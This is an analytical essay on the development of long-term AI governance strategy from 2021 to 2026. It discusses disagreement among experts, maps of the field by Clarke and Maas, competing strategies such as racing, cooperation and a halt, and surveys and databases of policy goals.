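His evidence for the lack of clarity came from his own conversations. Over the previous few years he had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible intermediate goals with other "veterans" of the field, and he reported very little consensus on which goals would do more good than harm. The veterans also disagreed about more basic matters, such as whether existential risk would be lower if AI progress were faster or slower, whether anyone could reliably align a broadly superhuman system built with roughly existing methods, and which routes to catastrophe or to a very good outcome were most likely.

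This is fairly good evidence that experienced people disagreed. In a long conversation, people can find out whether they really disagree or are just using words differently, which is hard to do in a questionnaire. Muehlhauser also had a strong reason to want agreement, since it would have helped him give money away.

But he didn't say how many people he had talked to, how he had chosen them, or how they divided on any particular goal. "Very little consensus" could describe an even split, or a group in which three quarters favour a goal and the rest think it dangerous. A funder might reasonably go ahead in the second case. Some of the veterans may also have hoped for grants, which would have given them a reason to argue for their own favourite goals. And their failure to agree, even after many hours of discussion, doesn't mean that none of them had the right answer.

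He added that there might be even less consensus than a few years earlier, partly because the field now had more veterans and hence more views. Growth alone can make unanimity rarer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each veteran independently has an 80% chance of favouring some goal. A group of five will all favour it about a third of the time ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$), but a group of fifteen will do so less than 4% of the time ($0.8^{15} \approx 0.035$), even though the average share in favour is 80% in both cases. So consensus may have fallen without the field knowing any less than before.

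The field was also taking more kinds of future seriously. Dafoe's September 2020 essay *AI Governance: Opportunity and Theory of Impact* described three perspectives on what advanced AI will be like. In the superintelligence perspective, the danger comes from one or a few artificial agents far more capable than people. In the ecology perspective, many different systems interact, some of them more like services or corporations than agents. In the general-purpose technology perspective, AI resembles electricity or steam power and changes war, wealth and politics even if no single system is especially powerful.

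These perspectives imply different work. Someone who expects superintelligence soon has reason to focus on helping the few groups likely to build it acquire the right safety expertise and culture. On the other two perspectives, the risk is spread over many more situations, and existing institutions matter more. For example, better sensors and autonomous weapons could make nuclear war more likely by threatening the forces that each side relies on to deter the other, even if no developer was careless or malicious. Dafoe gave weight to all three perspectives, which left him with more questions to consider, so he thought setting priorities had become both harder and more important. If other veterans also began to give weight to all three, they agree less than before because they gave up a picture that was too simple.

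### The comparison with biosecurity

Muehlhauser expected some disagreement, because AI governance is a "wicked problem", one that people struggle even to define, and it requires long-range forecasts that perhaps nobody can make. But longtermists who work on pandemics and biological weapons face some of the same difficulties. Open Philanthropy funded them too, and his impression was that strategic consensus, or at least clarity, had been harder to reach in AI governance. So a concern for the distant future can't be the whole explanation.

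He gave no reason for the difference, but a list of projects published six months later suggests one. In *Concrete Biosecurity Projects (some of which could be big)* (2022), Snyder-Beattie and Alley proposed projects such as a centre for detecting biological threats early. They thought most of the projects could reduce the risk of a biological catastrophe by more than about 1%. They had not investigated the details thoroughly, and their confidence in particular approaches varied widely.

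Their doubts were mainly about whether a given approach would work. If it does, earlier warning gives people more time to respond, which is good in nearly any scenario. AI governance has fewer goals like this because governments and companies badly want the technology they are supposed to restrain, and can often turn a safety measure to their own advantage in a race. Hardly anyone wants a pandemic, so efforts to prevent one are less open to this kind of double use, although some research on dangerous pathogens is.

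A field with clearer goals still has bottlenecks. A later post, *AIxBio looks pretty bad*, drew on conversations with people at the frontier of biosecurity and reported that they had a clear plan and available funding, but lacked entrepreneurial people who could take on a big project and carry it out by themselves. This is one person's impression, but it is what we would expect from the account of binding constraints in development economics. If AI governance ever got the clarity that Muehlhauser wanted, a shortage of such people would probably hold it back next.

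### A dispute about whether goal-setting is hard

The day after Muehlhauser's 2021 post appeared, a reader who had been advising government officials on long-term decisions challenged part of it in the comments. The reader agreed that the field lacked clear goals, but thought this was because almost nobody had tried to set them. Longtermists, the reader argued, had produced impressive forecasts but published very little work that planners elsewhere would consider basic, such as listing plausible goals, describing possible near-term futures, testing the assumptions behind a plan, or rehearsing a crisis in a tabletop exercise. When the reader asked people at several leading organisations about gaps in the research, they repeatedly said nobody was working out goals and the policies to reach them. Some called this a key bottleneck, or said the work was a job for another organisation.

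The reader had also found the work fairly easy. One goal was for people with influence over AI to be well equipped to make good decisions if a crunch time came. Specific policies followed from it, such as clear lines of responsibility when armed forces buy AI software. The reader would have been surprised if longtermists who looked into these proposals had objected.

Muehlhauser replied that little such work was under way at any one time, but that over the years people had done a fair amount of it without publishing it. It had usually failed to convince anyone not already sympathetic to its conclusions. He said there was no consensus even on goals like the reader's, which he paraphrased as making governments generically smarter about AI policy. In some cases, though, critics thought such a goal would make little difference rather than do harm. The reader was still surprised by the lack of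 progress and wanted to see more of the work in public. The reader added that being smart was not enough, since officials also need good incentives and room to act.

The reader was satisfied with a goal that seemed sound and led to sensible policies, while Muehlhauser wanted a case strong enough to convince people who doubted it. It may well be easy to meet the reader's standard and very hard to meet Muehlhauser's. The reader's own goal, equipping officials to decide well, shows why. It avoids most of the disagreement by leaving the disputed questions to whoever is in office at the time.

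That may be a good reason to pursue it. By the arithmetic in Muehlhauser's footnote, a goal that might turn out not to matter is much easier to justify than one that might do harm, and a hits-based funder can afford to fund many such goals. Open Philanthropy was already paying for training and advice for governments.

His point about unpublished work weakens the reader's argument, since someone who looks only at published research will miss earlier attempts. But when a private memo fails to persuade people, the argument may have been poor, the question may have been too hard, or the readers may have been too attached to their own views. Outsiders can't tell which while the memo stays private, and the next researcher can't learn from its mistakes. The failures he described are therefore compatible with both views of how hard the work is. A field could fail even at a tractable task if it did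 its strategy research in private, in small amounts and without building on earlier attempts.

Three months later the reader, weeatquince (2021), published *A practical guide to long-term planning*, which gathers methods that governments and others use for long-term decisions and recommends them to longtermists. Weeatquince concedes that feedback on what works is slow, so these methods have an imperfect record too.

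### What to build in the meantime

Like Flynn before him, Muehlhauser advised most people to prepare for a time when the strategy would be clearer. He suggested choosing jobs partly for what they teach and building a reputation for good judgement through years of dedicated service. He also encouraged people to recruit and train more thoughtful longtermists.

The aim was to be in a position to help during crunch time, which he thought could last from 1 to 20 years. If it came before 2100, he thought it would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060 and last between 2 and 15 years. Many of the most important decisions would then be made by technology and national security officials in the US, China and a few other places, by leading AI companies with very large amounts of computing power, and possibly by a few semiconductor firms. He called these guesses and did not argue for them, although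 the advice depends on them. Someone who entered government in 2021 could be senior by 2040 but would still have been fairly junior in 2026.

Muehlhauser also expected this preparation to improve the strategy itself. In most cases, he recommended that people who wanted to do strategy research first study many relevant subjects, talk at length with veterans, and work in a key government or a top AI company, ideally both. They would then know what the people in charge can do. Alternatively, they could answer a narrow question that a more experienced person had identified as important, even if they didn't fully understand why.

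In his 2020 essay, Dafoe had given a more general argument for investing in people. He argued that research first produces assets, which later help someone such as a chief executive, a general or a head of state make an important decision well. These assets include answers to questions, a shared understanding of the risks, competent advisers, and the credibility and connections those advisers need to be heard.

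He contrasted this with a "product model", which values research mainly for the specific answers it gives. That model suits vaccine research, where everyone knows what the product is for. In AI governance, he estimated that perhaps 80% of the value of research comes from something other than the product, mostly the expertise, networks and authority a field builds up while doing it. For technical work on AI safety, he put the share lower, but still above half. Most researchers should nevertheless concentrate on producing good research, because that is largely how they gain expertise and authority.

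Dafoe's main example was international control of AI. He predicted that any detailed plan written many years ahead was almost certain to fail, though people would learn a lot from trying to write one. The history of nuclear weapons illustrates both points. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913 and helped the physicist Leo Szilard see early on that the world would need some form of global control. But when governments attempted it in 1945 and 1946, the outcome depended on bargaining between the US and the Soviet Union, on technical details, and on the character of a few officials. The most serious American plan, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, existed because of the technical brilliance of people like Robert Oppenheimer. General Leslie Groves nearly stopped it, and Bernard Baruch later distorted it and argued for it badly. Nobody could have written the right plan for 1946 in 1913, or even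 in 1940. Dafoe thought it would have helped to have a supply of experts who could adapt to the situation and whom the decision-makers trusted.

If he is right, weak research looks better in the calculation. If a study's verdict is worth 10 units and makes up only a fifth of the study's total value, the study is worth 50 units. However, the 80% is only his rough estimate, and it is hard to test. It implies that research can be well worth funding even when its conclusions are of little use, a belief that suits Dafoe, who headed a research centre that Open Philanthropy was funding. The two men's advice is also not independent, since Dafoe thanked Muehlhauser for comments on the essay and Muehlhauser referred his readers to Dafoe's model.

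### Whether the hedge could do harm

Investing in people is a hedge against not knowing which goals are good, because capable people can change direction, while laws often can't be redirected. But it is also somewhat uncertain whether investing in people does more good than harm.

The formula for the value of a study also applies to a person. Say an official will one day choose whether to bring about the uncertain goal from the earlier example, and will judge correctly whether it helps or harms with probability $q$. The official's expected contribution is then $50(2q-1)$ units. This is 50 if the official is certain to judge correctly, but only 10 if the field has learned little by then and $q$ is 0.6. So the hedge works well only if clarity improves before crunch time, or if people in senior posts can see things that strategists in 2021 could not. The researchers who briefed Nunn and Lugar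 in 1991 were ready when their opportunity came, but they also knew which outcome they wanted.

If $q$ falls below one half, the contribution becomes negative. At 0.4 it is −10 units, and the funder would have done better to leave the person in another career. $q$ can easily fall this low for intelligent people. Someone who joins an AI company to make it safer may come to see whatever helps the company as good for safety, and an official in a defence ministry may come to see a race as unavoidable.

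The argument about this hedge continued after 2021. Asya Bergal's March 2026 post, *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, defends efforts to bring more people into work on catastrophic risks. Her team at Coefficient Giving spent over $150 million on such efforts in 2025. In the team's 2023 survey, 60% of respondents named a programme or organisation it had funded among the four main influences on their careers. This is good evidence that field-building changes what some people do. But the survey covered people who were already working on these risks or seemed likely to, so it can't show how many others the same programmes led into other work. It also can't show whether the respondents' work is good for the world. Bergal acknowledges that field-building can do harm, but expects it to be very positive when thoughtful, well-informed people carry it out.

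One commenter objected that earlier efforts to build a community around existential risk had, loosely speaking, led to the founding of the AI companies DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. In the commenter's view, if one counts those companies, the efforts had probably done much more harm than good. (Muehlhauser's 2020 list of grants includes a 2017 grant to OpenAI.) Someone replied that anyone who blames the movement for the companies must also credit it for the people now working to prevent a catastrophe, and that without it the world would be facing the same risks with less understanding. They added that so many other people and so much other money have since gone into AI that an additional recruit from now on can hardly speed it up much.

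Figures from MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, support the reply for ordinary recruits. According to another comment, its alumni in safety jobs outnumber those in jobs that advance AI capabilities by eight to one. At that ratio, the programme does good overall unless the average person in a capabilities job does more than eight times as much harm as the average person in a safety job does good. The commenter thought the comparison strongly favoured the programme, because far fewer people work on safety and each additional person there matters more. But averages are a poor guide if a few people have most of the influence. One alumnus who founds a leading AI company could outweigh hundreds of colleagues, for good or ill, and nobody can identify that person when the programme makes its offers.

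Another participant in the discussion thought it was fairly predictable whether a class of projects would do good or harm, although individual organisations might turn out either way. Projects are likely to do harm if they mostly move people into places that reward them for building more powerful AI or for becoming more powerful themselves. They are likely to do good if they put people where their main incentive is to help others understand accurately what is happening. This rough rule is awkward for the advice of 2021, because leading AI companies and national security agencies are among the places where Muehlhauser expected the most important decisions, and among those most likely to reward people for seeking power.

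## 2022: maps of the field and its competing strategies

Much of the strategic work Muehlhauser described had stayed in private memos and conversations, so newcomers could hardly tell what people in the field were doing, let alone why they disagreed. In 2022 Sam Clarke published an overview of the work, and Matthijs Maas began a more ambitious comparison of the strategies behind it.

### Five kinds of work and about 60 people

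Clarke (2022), in *The longtermist AI governance landscape*, places the work on a spectrum from foundational to applied.

- Strategy research looks for high-level goals that would clearly improve the odds of a good outcome. Forecasts of transformative AI belong here, because slowly training a large body of experts makes less sense if it is only a few years away.
- Tactics research looks for a plan to reach such a goal. One example is the Windfall Clause, a tool for sharing out the gains from AI, which would give developers less reason to race.
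- Policy development turns a plan into a recommendation that officials could adopt, down to the exact wording. Clarke's examples include a white paper on how governments could monitor AI development.
- Advocacy means working out who should make the request, to whom and when. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, argued for a commitment to keep AI out of nuclear command and control.
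- Implementation is what civil servants or company staff do afterwards. In the nuclear case, defence officials would have to write the commitment into their purchasing rules and check that suppliers kept to it.

Field-building, such as fellowships and courses, is outside the spectrum because it brings people into the field rather than producing plans. Clarke guessed that around 60 people worked in AI governance out of concern for the very long term. If they had been divided evenly among field-building and the five kinds of work, each would have had ten people.

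Like Flynn in 2017, Clarke put research before recommendations, but he didn't tell most people to wait. He thought policy work was worth doing even when nobody could be sure that a policy was robustly good, because the field should start learning how to make policy before crunch time. For the time being he favoured general measures, such as giving governments a way to monitor AI, and the few specific ideas that seemed obviously good. One reader asked for a case study of an idea that had gone all the way from strategy research to implementation, and doubted that any idea in AI governance had done so. In early 2022, therefore, the spectrum mostly described how the work ought to fit together.

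Another reader pointed out that many of the organisations on Clarke's lists were not themselves longtermist. Very few people at CSET or The Future Society, a policy think tank, worked from a longtermist perspective. The share was higher at DeepMind and OpenAI, though still not a majority, while most or all of the people at FHI and on Open Philanthropy's AI team were longtermists. Clarke agreed. Estimating the size of the field from the organisations he named would therefore have given a figure far too high. Yet Clarke counted CSET's research on semiconductor supply chains as strategy research, and Muehlhauser had found it among the most informative work of recent years. People who don't share the longtermist outlook can therefore sometimes supply strategic insight, even if a funder finds it hard to commission.

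Clarke noted that a better version would include how much effort went into each kind of work, where the largest gaps were, and who would be suited to fill them. Without this information, the overview could help a newcomer find a place in the field but couldn't show a funder where another $1 million would do the most good.

*A Map to Navigate AI Governance*, another overview from the same period, covers the applied end in more detail. It describes 17 activities and three pathways through them: government rules, norms that an industry sets for itself, and a single company's own policies. In the government pathway, researchers' findings become recommendations, advocates take these to officials, and legislators pass a law. An agency then issues guidance, and a standards body may specify what compliance means in technical terms. Inside the company, compliance staff interpret the requirements,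 executives adjust the business, and quality testers change their checks. The managers of AI development change how they work only after these steps. Inspectors or auditors check the resulting records, and someone may evaluate whether the law worked some years later. A strategist who has chosen a good goal still depends on all these people to carry it out.

The map leaves out military and national security work, as well as supply chains and trade, because its writers knew too little about them or found them too specific. Those are two of the areas where Muehlhauser expected decisions to matter most.

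It also left out journalists, artists and film-makers. When a reader objected, one reason given in reply was that it is hard to ensure such indirect influence does good overall. The example was *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's book on dangerous cars. The book set off the American consumer movement, but it also provoked the Powell Memorandum, a call for business to organise politically, which arguably helped companies capture US policymaking. The same kind of doubt led Muehlhauser to set goals aside, and it applies equally to a public campaign about AI.

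### Comparison as the missing piece

Maas's series *Strategic Perspectives on Long-term AI Governance* divides the field's work into four orders.

1. Understanding the problem: when transformative AI might arrive, how suddenly, with what warning signs, and how governments are likely to treat it by default.
2. Listing the options: which companies and states matter, what tools each has, and what people, money and proposals the field can draw on.
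3. Forming theories of victory from those options.
4. Comparing those theories, to find out where they support one another and where they conflict.

Maas considered the existing work on the first three rich and nuanced, but it had not persuaded much of the field to adopt a shared view. He intended his project to supply the fourth. This could help, in part because many researchers didn't know what others were working on or which assumptions had led them to it.

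Comparing strategies can clear up only some disagreements, though. Suppose one group wants to halt AI development and another thinks a halt is hopeless. A good comparison might show that they differ only on whether states could detect a secret data centre. That would be progress, but someone would still have to study detection itself to settle the question. Mapping the field's disagreements could bring people closer together if most came from hidden assumptions, but it would achieve much less if people already knew why they disagreed and only lacked evidence.

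### The fifteen perspectives

In July 2022 Maas introduced the perspectives in *Strategic Perspectives on Transformative AI Governance*, the opening post of the series, drawing on more than two years of focused conversations. He named fourteen and left the last one open for any he had missed.

| Perspective | Its advice in brief |
|---|---|
| Exploratory | We know too little to act safely, so do research first |
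| Pivotal Engineering | Align the first human-level AI at the only attempt, then take one decisive step against unsafe systems |
| Prosaic Engineering | Improve safety tools on today's systems and get companies to use them |
| Partisan | Pick a champion that is safe or has good values and help it win the race |
| Coalitional | Set up a joint AI programme to avoid a race and share the benefits |
| Anticipatory | Make rules now that are written for future transformative AI |
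| Path-setting | Make rules for today's AI that set good precedents |
| Adaptation-enabling | Keep new institutions flexible so that they can change later |
| Network-building | Build a talented, influential community that can give advice at crunch time |
| Environment-shaping | Improve institutions, norms and cooperation so that later decisions go better |
| Containing | Delay transformative AI or make sure nobody builds it |
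| System-changing | Change the world fundamentally, because good outcomes depend on it |
| Skeptical | Wait and see |
| Prioritarian | Work on other existential risks first |
| "Perspective X" | Something else entirely |

Several rows of the table match earlier advice. Flynn's 2017 post was largely Exploratory, and Muehlhauser's suggestion that people build careers and reputations for crunch time was Network-building. The field was also thinly spread, with fourteen named positions for a group that Clarke guessed numbered about 60 people.

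Some rows combine beliefs that should be separate. The Skeptical perspective covers people who think transformative AI is impossible, people who don't give the long-term future moral priority, and people who think nobody can reliably influence that future. An impressive new AI system should make the first group less confident but gives the other two no reason to change their minds.

Maas also placed the perspectives on a grid according to how optimistic each was about technology and about governance. A reader worried that this made a strategy seem to follow automatically from two beliefs. The reader argued that someone's strategy may reveal a lot about their optimism, but that many strategies are compatible with the same levels of optimism, and picking the best one would take far more dimensions. Maas agreed that the format had many drawbacks.

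### Three perspectives and three next steps

The conflicts are easier to see if three funders hold the Partisan, Coalitional and Containing perspectives and each has $1 million to spend.

The Partisan funder believes that the race will go on whatever anyone does, that a careful developer could make its system safe in time, and that the winner will be able to protect everyone else. It therefore helps such a developer stay ahead, for instance by paying for better security so that rivals can't steal its models. The Coalitional funder believes that the main danger comes from haste, and that rivals would rather share the technology than risk losing the race. It pays for talks about a joint programme, which might have to share some of the secrets that the Partisan funder wants to guard. The Containing funder believes that nobody, alone or together, can make such a system safe soon, but that states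 could enforce a halt. It funds enforcement methods and a campaign for a halt, which would stop both of the other projects if it succeeded.

*Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (SammyDMartin, Bullock and Katzke, 2024) examines a similar choice. Its Strategic Advantage strategy is close to the Partisan perspective: the US, perhaps with allies, fully or nearly nationalises its AI companies and races to build aligned AI. Global Moratorium is close to Containing. Cooperative Development shares the Coalitional aim of avoiding a race, but relies on several trustworthy, regulated developers instead of a single joint programme.

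They varied two assumptions: how hard it is to align AI and how long it will take to arrive. If AI is twenty years or more away, they favour Cooperative Development even if alignment is hard, because there is time for research and ordinary regulation to work. If AI is less than five years away and alignment is easy, they favour Strategic Advantage. If AI is coming soon and alignment is very hard, they favour a moratorium, because the system would be uncontrollable whoever built it. If AI is coming soon and alignment is moderately hard, they recommend either racing or stopping, depending on fairly small differences in how hard alignment is and on other assumptions.

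These results show how each assumption affects the case for each strategy, not which strategy is best overall. SammyDMartin and colleagues assume for the exercise that all three strategies are feasible and that the reader has no prior preference among them, though they think a moratorium would be the hardest to get governments to adopt and Cooperative Development the easiest.

One commenter raised a more serious problem. It isn't enough to think that alignment is probably easy, because a mistake about this would cost far more than an unnecessary moratorium. Suppose, with invented numbers, that building the system does 10 units of good if alignment is easy and 100 units of harm if it is hard, while a successful moratorium does 5 units of good either way. If $p$ is the chance that alignment is hard, building is better only when

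$$10(1-p) - 100p > 5$$

which requires $p$ to be below about 4.5%. Two people who put the chance at 3% and 8% would both say that alignment is very likely easy, and they should still back opposite strategies. The calculation leaves out the chance that a campaign for a moratorium fails. It also leaves out the commenter's own exception, a moratorium that lasts forever and so prevents safe AI too.

The order in which people try the strategies also matters. SammyDMartin and colleagues think a world of regulated cooperation could tighten its rules into a moratorium, or turn to a national race if it had to. But a country that had already started racing for dominance would struggle to persuade rivals to cooperate. A moratorium could later give way to cooperation, although chips might improve in the meantime and make progress very fast once the limits were lifted. This applies Flynn's argument about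 path dependence to whole strategies, and it favours Cooperative Development for anyone unsure which assumptions are right.

### Levers to pull together

A reader of Maas's introduction agreed with ten of the perspectives but doubted that it made sense to think in these terms. The reader argued that there are many ways to make the future go better and that people should do more or less all of them as opportunities arise. The reader rewrote the table as a list of levers, replacing the Partisan perspective with increasing the leader's lead and making the leader wiser, and the Coalitional one with coordination among AI companies to slow down.

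The rewritten list makes the two sound almost compatible, but they still conflict. A company with a long lead has time to slow down, and a wise one might choose to. But if only the leader slows down, it loses its lead, and if its backers have spent years treating the other companies as opponents, those companies may not trust a proposal to slow down together.

In his reply, Maas accepted much of the criticism. He said the word "perspective" wrongly suggested that people had to pick one, when he meant loose clusters of views. While the field was so uncertain about AI and politics, he thought a portfolio of approaches was probably better than choosing one as the consensus. But as people become more confident about a particular scenario, some approaches become worse investments than others, and some actions work against each other. An Anticipatory strategist would talk to officials openly about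 human-level AI, while some versions of Path-setting, Network-building and Pivotal Engineering would rather avoid the subject. Partisan actions could tie the whole community to one side and make Coalitional ones harder.

A portfolio makes sense only if its projects don't interfere with each other too much. If two projects would each do 10 units of good alone, and interference between them removes $c$ units, doing both is worth $20 - c$, which beats doing one only if $c$ is less than 10. For safety tools and a fellowship for officials, $c$ is probably close to zero. For a public campaign to help one country win and a diplomatic effort to bring its rival into a joint programme, it could easily be more than 10. So there is a strong case for a portfolio for most pairs in the table, but not for the few where the choice matters most.

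Maas's own preferences fit this pattern. By default he would combine six perspectives: Exploratory, Prosaic Engineering, Path-setting, Adaptation-enabling, Network-building and Environment-shaping. Most of these provide information, keep options open or support other strategies. If AI were coming extremely soon, he would switch to Anticipatory and Pivotal Engineering if the chances of aligning it were reasonably good, and to Containing if they were extremely low. His plan does not include the Partisan or Coalitional perspectives. He held these views weakly and warned that his training in international law probably biased him towards regulation.

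A portfolio also needs a manager. One participant in the discussion suggested dividing a finite budget among the perspectives, but conceded that this was very top-down and that people would actually do as they liked. A large funder could come closest to managing the portfolio, but even Open Philanthropy controlled only its own grants. Most groups would have to avoid interfering with one another without central direction, which would at least require knowing one another's plans. A map of the field can help with this even if it doesn't rank the strategies.

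The series stopped after two posts. Maas told a reader that it would continue, though probably as a long report, which was still in draft. The planned entries would have given each perspective's assumptions, internal disagreements, historical analogies and recommended actions. Maas had also promised to discuss how the perspectives were distributed across the field and four ways of navigating between them. Another reader had suggested adding what evidence should change someone's mind about each perspective, including events to watch for over the coming years, and Maas said he would try. This might have been the most useful part, because it would have given people with different strategies something to test. Apart from a linked database, the two posts gave readers names for the positions but few of the arguments for choosing among them.

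### A review that lists without ranking

Maas took up the mapping again in *Advanced AI Governance* (2023), a three-part literature review for the Institute for Law & AI. Its stated aims include untangling the field, making it easier to enter, and making policy proposals easier to compare, all of which would contribute to greater strategic clarity or coherence.

- Problem-clarifying work covers the technology, the organisations likely to deploy it, the conditions for governing it, and lessons from theory and history.
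- Option-identifying work covers the actors whose decisions matter, the tools each of them has, and the ways in which others might influence them.
- Prescriptive work covers priorities, rules of thumb for good policy, and specific proposals.

These parts roughly match the first three of Maas's four orders. The review contains very little of the fourth, comparison, which he had called the missing piece in 2022. Its policy proposals are "presented without comparison or prioritization", and they include both permanent bans on some forms of advanced AI and a multinational consortium to build it.

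The catalogue's historical cases are useful, but they don't settle which strategy to choose. Maas cites a count of 74 states that decided to build or use nuclear reactors, of which ten acquired nuclear weapons and seven began a weapons programme but abandoned it. Someone with the Containing perspective would find this encouraging. But the review also lists the network through which the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan sold nuclear secrets, and Cold War secrecy rules that did little to stop the spread of weapons. It also covers the sharing of safety measures. The US deliberately leaked the design of its nuclear weapon locks to the Soviet Union, a rival, but did not give similar locks to Pakistan, a partner, because American law forbade it. Readers can find a precedent for their view, and probably one for the opposite view too. To draw a lesson, a researcher would have to judge which cases most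 resemble AI, and that depends on the disputed assumptions about the technology.

Maas estimated that the review captured at best about 70% of the work on many of its questions, partly because much of the field's research was unpublished. He had also found more organised research on the problem than on concrete proposals. In the conclusion he wrote that the review had "not remotely achieved" its goals, as no single document could. The review still eased one difficulty Muehlhauser had described, because newcomers could now find out what others had published before starting from nothing. By late 2023 the field had a long list of options but still no agreed way to choose between them.

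### Later maps

Most of the maps from 2025 and 2026 record what governments and organisations are doing. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025) tried out a way of classifying more than 950 laws, standards and other governance documents by the risks and industries they cover. Brookings' *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* presented a scheme that sorts policy instruments into layers, from abstract to concrete. It counted eight layers in 2020 and 15 in 2025. Such maps can show which risks the rules neglect, but a gap is a reason to act only if somebody has a good rule to fill it.

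Others map the people involved. Bloomberg Government's *Mapping the Main Power Players in AI Policy* (2026) introduced an interactive map of the companies, lobbyists and money around AI policy in Washington. *Mapping the U.S. AI Policy Landscape*, a project from the same year, still in beta, covers AI companies, safety groups, legislators, investors, unions and the media. It aims to show where each stands on questions such as what AI can do and what public policy is for. Its creators also hope to bring some of these groups together in a new alliance. The map would have been much less useful to a strategist in 2022, when far fewer organisations were fighting over AI policy.

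In *The US AI policy landscape*, the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours picks out the five American policy institutions that it guesses have the most influence on AI, and names specific places to work within each. This helps someone choose an employer, but they would still have to decide what to push for once they got there.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) is the clearest successor to Maas's project. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that has warned about AI for many years. They describe four scenarios and rate each on how much of each main risk it involves. They also list about 400 research questions and mark the most important.

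| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt: states build the means to stop dangerous AI, then use them | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project: the US government races for dominance | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch: companies continue with little regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage: great powers hold one another back by threatening sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

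"Bad lock-in" means that harmful values or conditions, such as a stable global dictatorship, become permanent. The halt clearly has the best ratings, and Barnett and Scher recommend building the ability to carry one out even though the political will for it was lacking. But the ratings are their own judgements of how dangerous each scenario would be, not of how likely it is to be achieved. Barnett and Scher list "difficult to implement" as a drawback of the halt, and a funder would have to weigh that against its low risk ratings.

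An appendix sets out the assumptions behind their preference. They assume that alignment is hard, that states could agree on a halt and enforce it, and that defensive technology will often fail against weapons such as engineered pathogens. They also assume that China winning the race would be about as bad as the US winning, since the winner's AI would probably be misaligned. Someone who rejected that last assumption would find the National Project more attractive, while someone more hopeful about defences would worry less about misuse under Light-Touch.

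Their scenarios also give a better example of interference than any in Maas's table. Stronger security at AI companies helps both the National Project and the halt by keeping dangerous systems away from terrorists and hostile states. But the Threat of Sabotage works only if security is good enough to stop terrorists and weak enough for rival governments to see and disrupt one another's projects. Under that scenario, a grant that kept every state out of a leading company's systems could remove the threat that was restraining the race.

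## 2022 to 2026: surveys of what practitioners think should be done

Maas's maps listed the field's strategies but didn't show how many people favoured each one. To find out, Michael Aird and Max Räuker of Rethink Priorities sent a survey in October and November 2022 to 229 people they had reason to think knew about longtermist AI governance, and 107 (47%) replied. Open Philanthropy commissioned the project. Aird and Räuker asked everyone the same questions and had a known sample, whereas Muehlhauser's evidence of disagreement had come from conversations with an unstated number of veterans.

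Respondents described their theory of victory, said how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 intermediate goals, and suggested other goals. They also estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI and the date when transformative AI would arrive.

Asking all these questions together can help explain disagreements. Suppose two people rate the training of future officials very differently. If one expects transformative AI in five years and the other in thirty, they may disagree only about timing, and better forecasts could lead them to agree. If they expect it at the same time and share a theory of victory, the disagreement must have another source, perhaps how much they think officials can do.

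The full results are restricted. At first, people had to request access to the folder that held them, and Aird approved every request. In July 2023 he opened the folder to anyone with the link, partly because his view of the risks and benefits had changed and partly because the folder had reached its limit on individual readers. A policy on sharing the contents still applies, so funders can learn from the ratings, but people can't freely debate in public why some goals were rated higher than others. Weeatquince had asked for this kind of open debate in 2021.

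Aird later described the report as a "201 level" overview of AI strategy, for people who already know the basics, and said that two training programmes had put it on their reading lists. He also regretted that the survey came just before ChatGPT and the events that followed. These opened new opportunities to influence policy, so he expected later readers to notice odd omissions.

### What 107 opinions can show

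The list of goals shows the range of options, and the spread of ratings shows how much informed people disagree about funding each one. But a funder can't determine from either whether achieving a goal would be good.

A funding rating combines several judgements, including how good a goal is and how achievable it is. In October 2022, someone who thought a licensing law for AI developers would be excellent might still have given work on it a low rating because they expected no legislature to pass one. A year later, they might have rated it much higher without changing their mind about the law itself.

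Averages can also hide disagreement. Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues argue in *Strategic Visions in AI Governance* that the choice of policy objectives depends greatly on a person's high-level view of how to get through the transition to powerful AI. If 50 people with one such view rate a goal at +2 and 50 with another rate it at −2, the average is zero, the same as if all 100 had thought the goal pointless. A funder should treat these cases very differently, because pursuing the disputed goal might do serious harm.

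The 107 respondents also may not represent all 229 people invited. Suppose 75 of the respondents, or 70%, favoured some goal. If none of the 122 people who didn't reply favoured it, support among everyone invited would be only 33%. If all 122 favoured it, support would be 86%. The true figure is probably well inside this range, but busy officials and people who find such questions unhelpful may have been less likely to reply.

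The choice of whom to invite is harder to correct for. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey in which the AI experts least familiar with AI safety concepts were the least worried about catastrophe. They may have been less worried because they knew less about the risks, or people who find the worry unconvincing may not study it. If the second explanation is right, a sample of people who know longtermist AI governance well leaves out many who looked at its premises briefly and rejected them.

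Shared influences matter even if everyone replies, because they lead people to make the same mistakes. If $n$ people's errors are equally large and the correlation between any two of them is $\rho$, their average is only as reliable as the average of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent people. With $n = 107$ and a modest correlation of 0.1, this comes to about nine. Surveying 1,000 such people would raise it only to about ten. Beyond a certain point, a larger sample measures the field's opinion more precisely but adds almost nothing about whether that opinion is right.

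Another reason to be cautious about ratings of governance goals is that they rest partly on forecasts about AI. *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* argues that the wide disagreement among AI experts is reason enough to distrust any particular expert's forecast. The ratings also rest on political judgements that nobody has had a chance to check against results.

### A list of 443 policy ideas

The survey also became one of the largest sources for a database of policy ideas that might reduce catastrophic risk from AI. Abi Olvera collected the first 443 ideas for Rethink Priorities between mid-2022 and early 2023, drawing on private documents, correspondence and public reports. Most were meant for the US and for the next five to ten years. The database let others find many ideas that people had kept in private files.

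The database includes ratings of each idea's expected impact, feasibility and specificity, and of how confident the rater was about the impact. A researcher can look for ideas that seem promising but vague, and an official can look up ideas for a particular agency before a meeting. But Olvera made most of the choices alone, often quickly, and sometimes guessed what rating an idea's original author would have given. Rethink Priorities warns that some ideas may do harm, and that no column records how much each could do.

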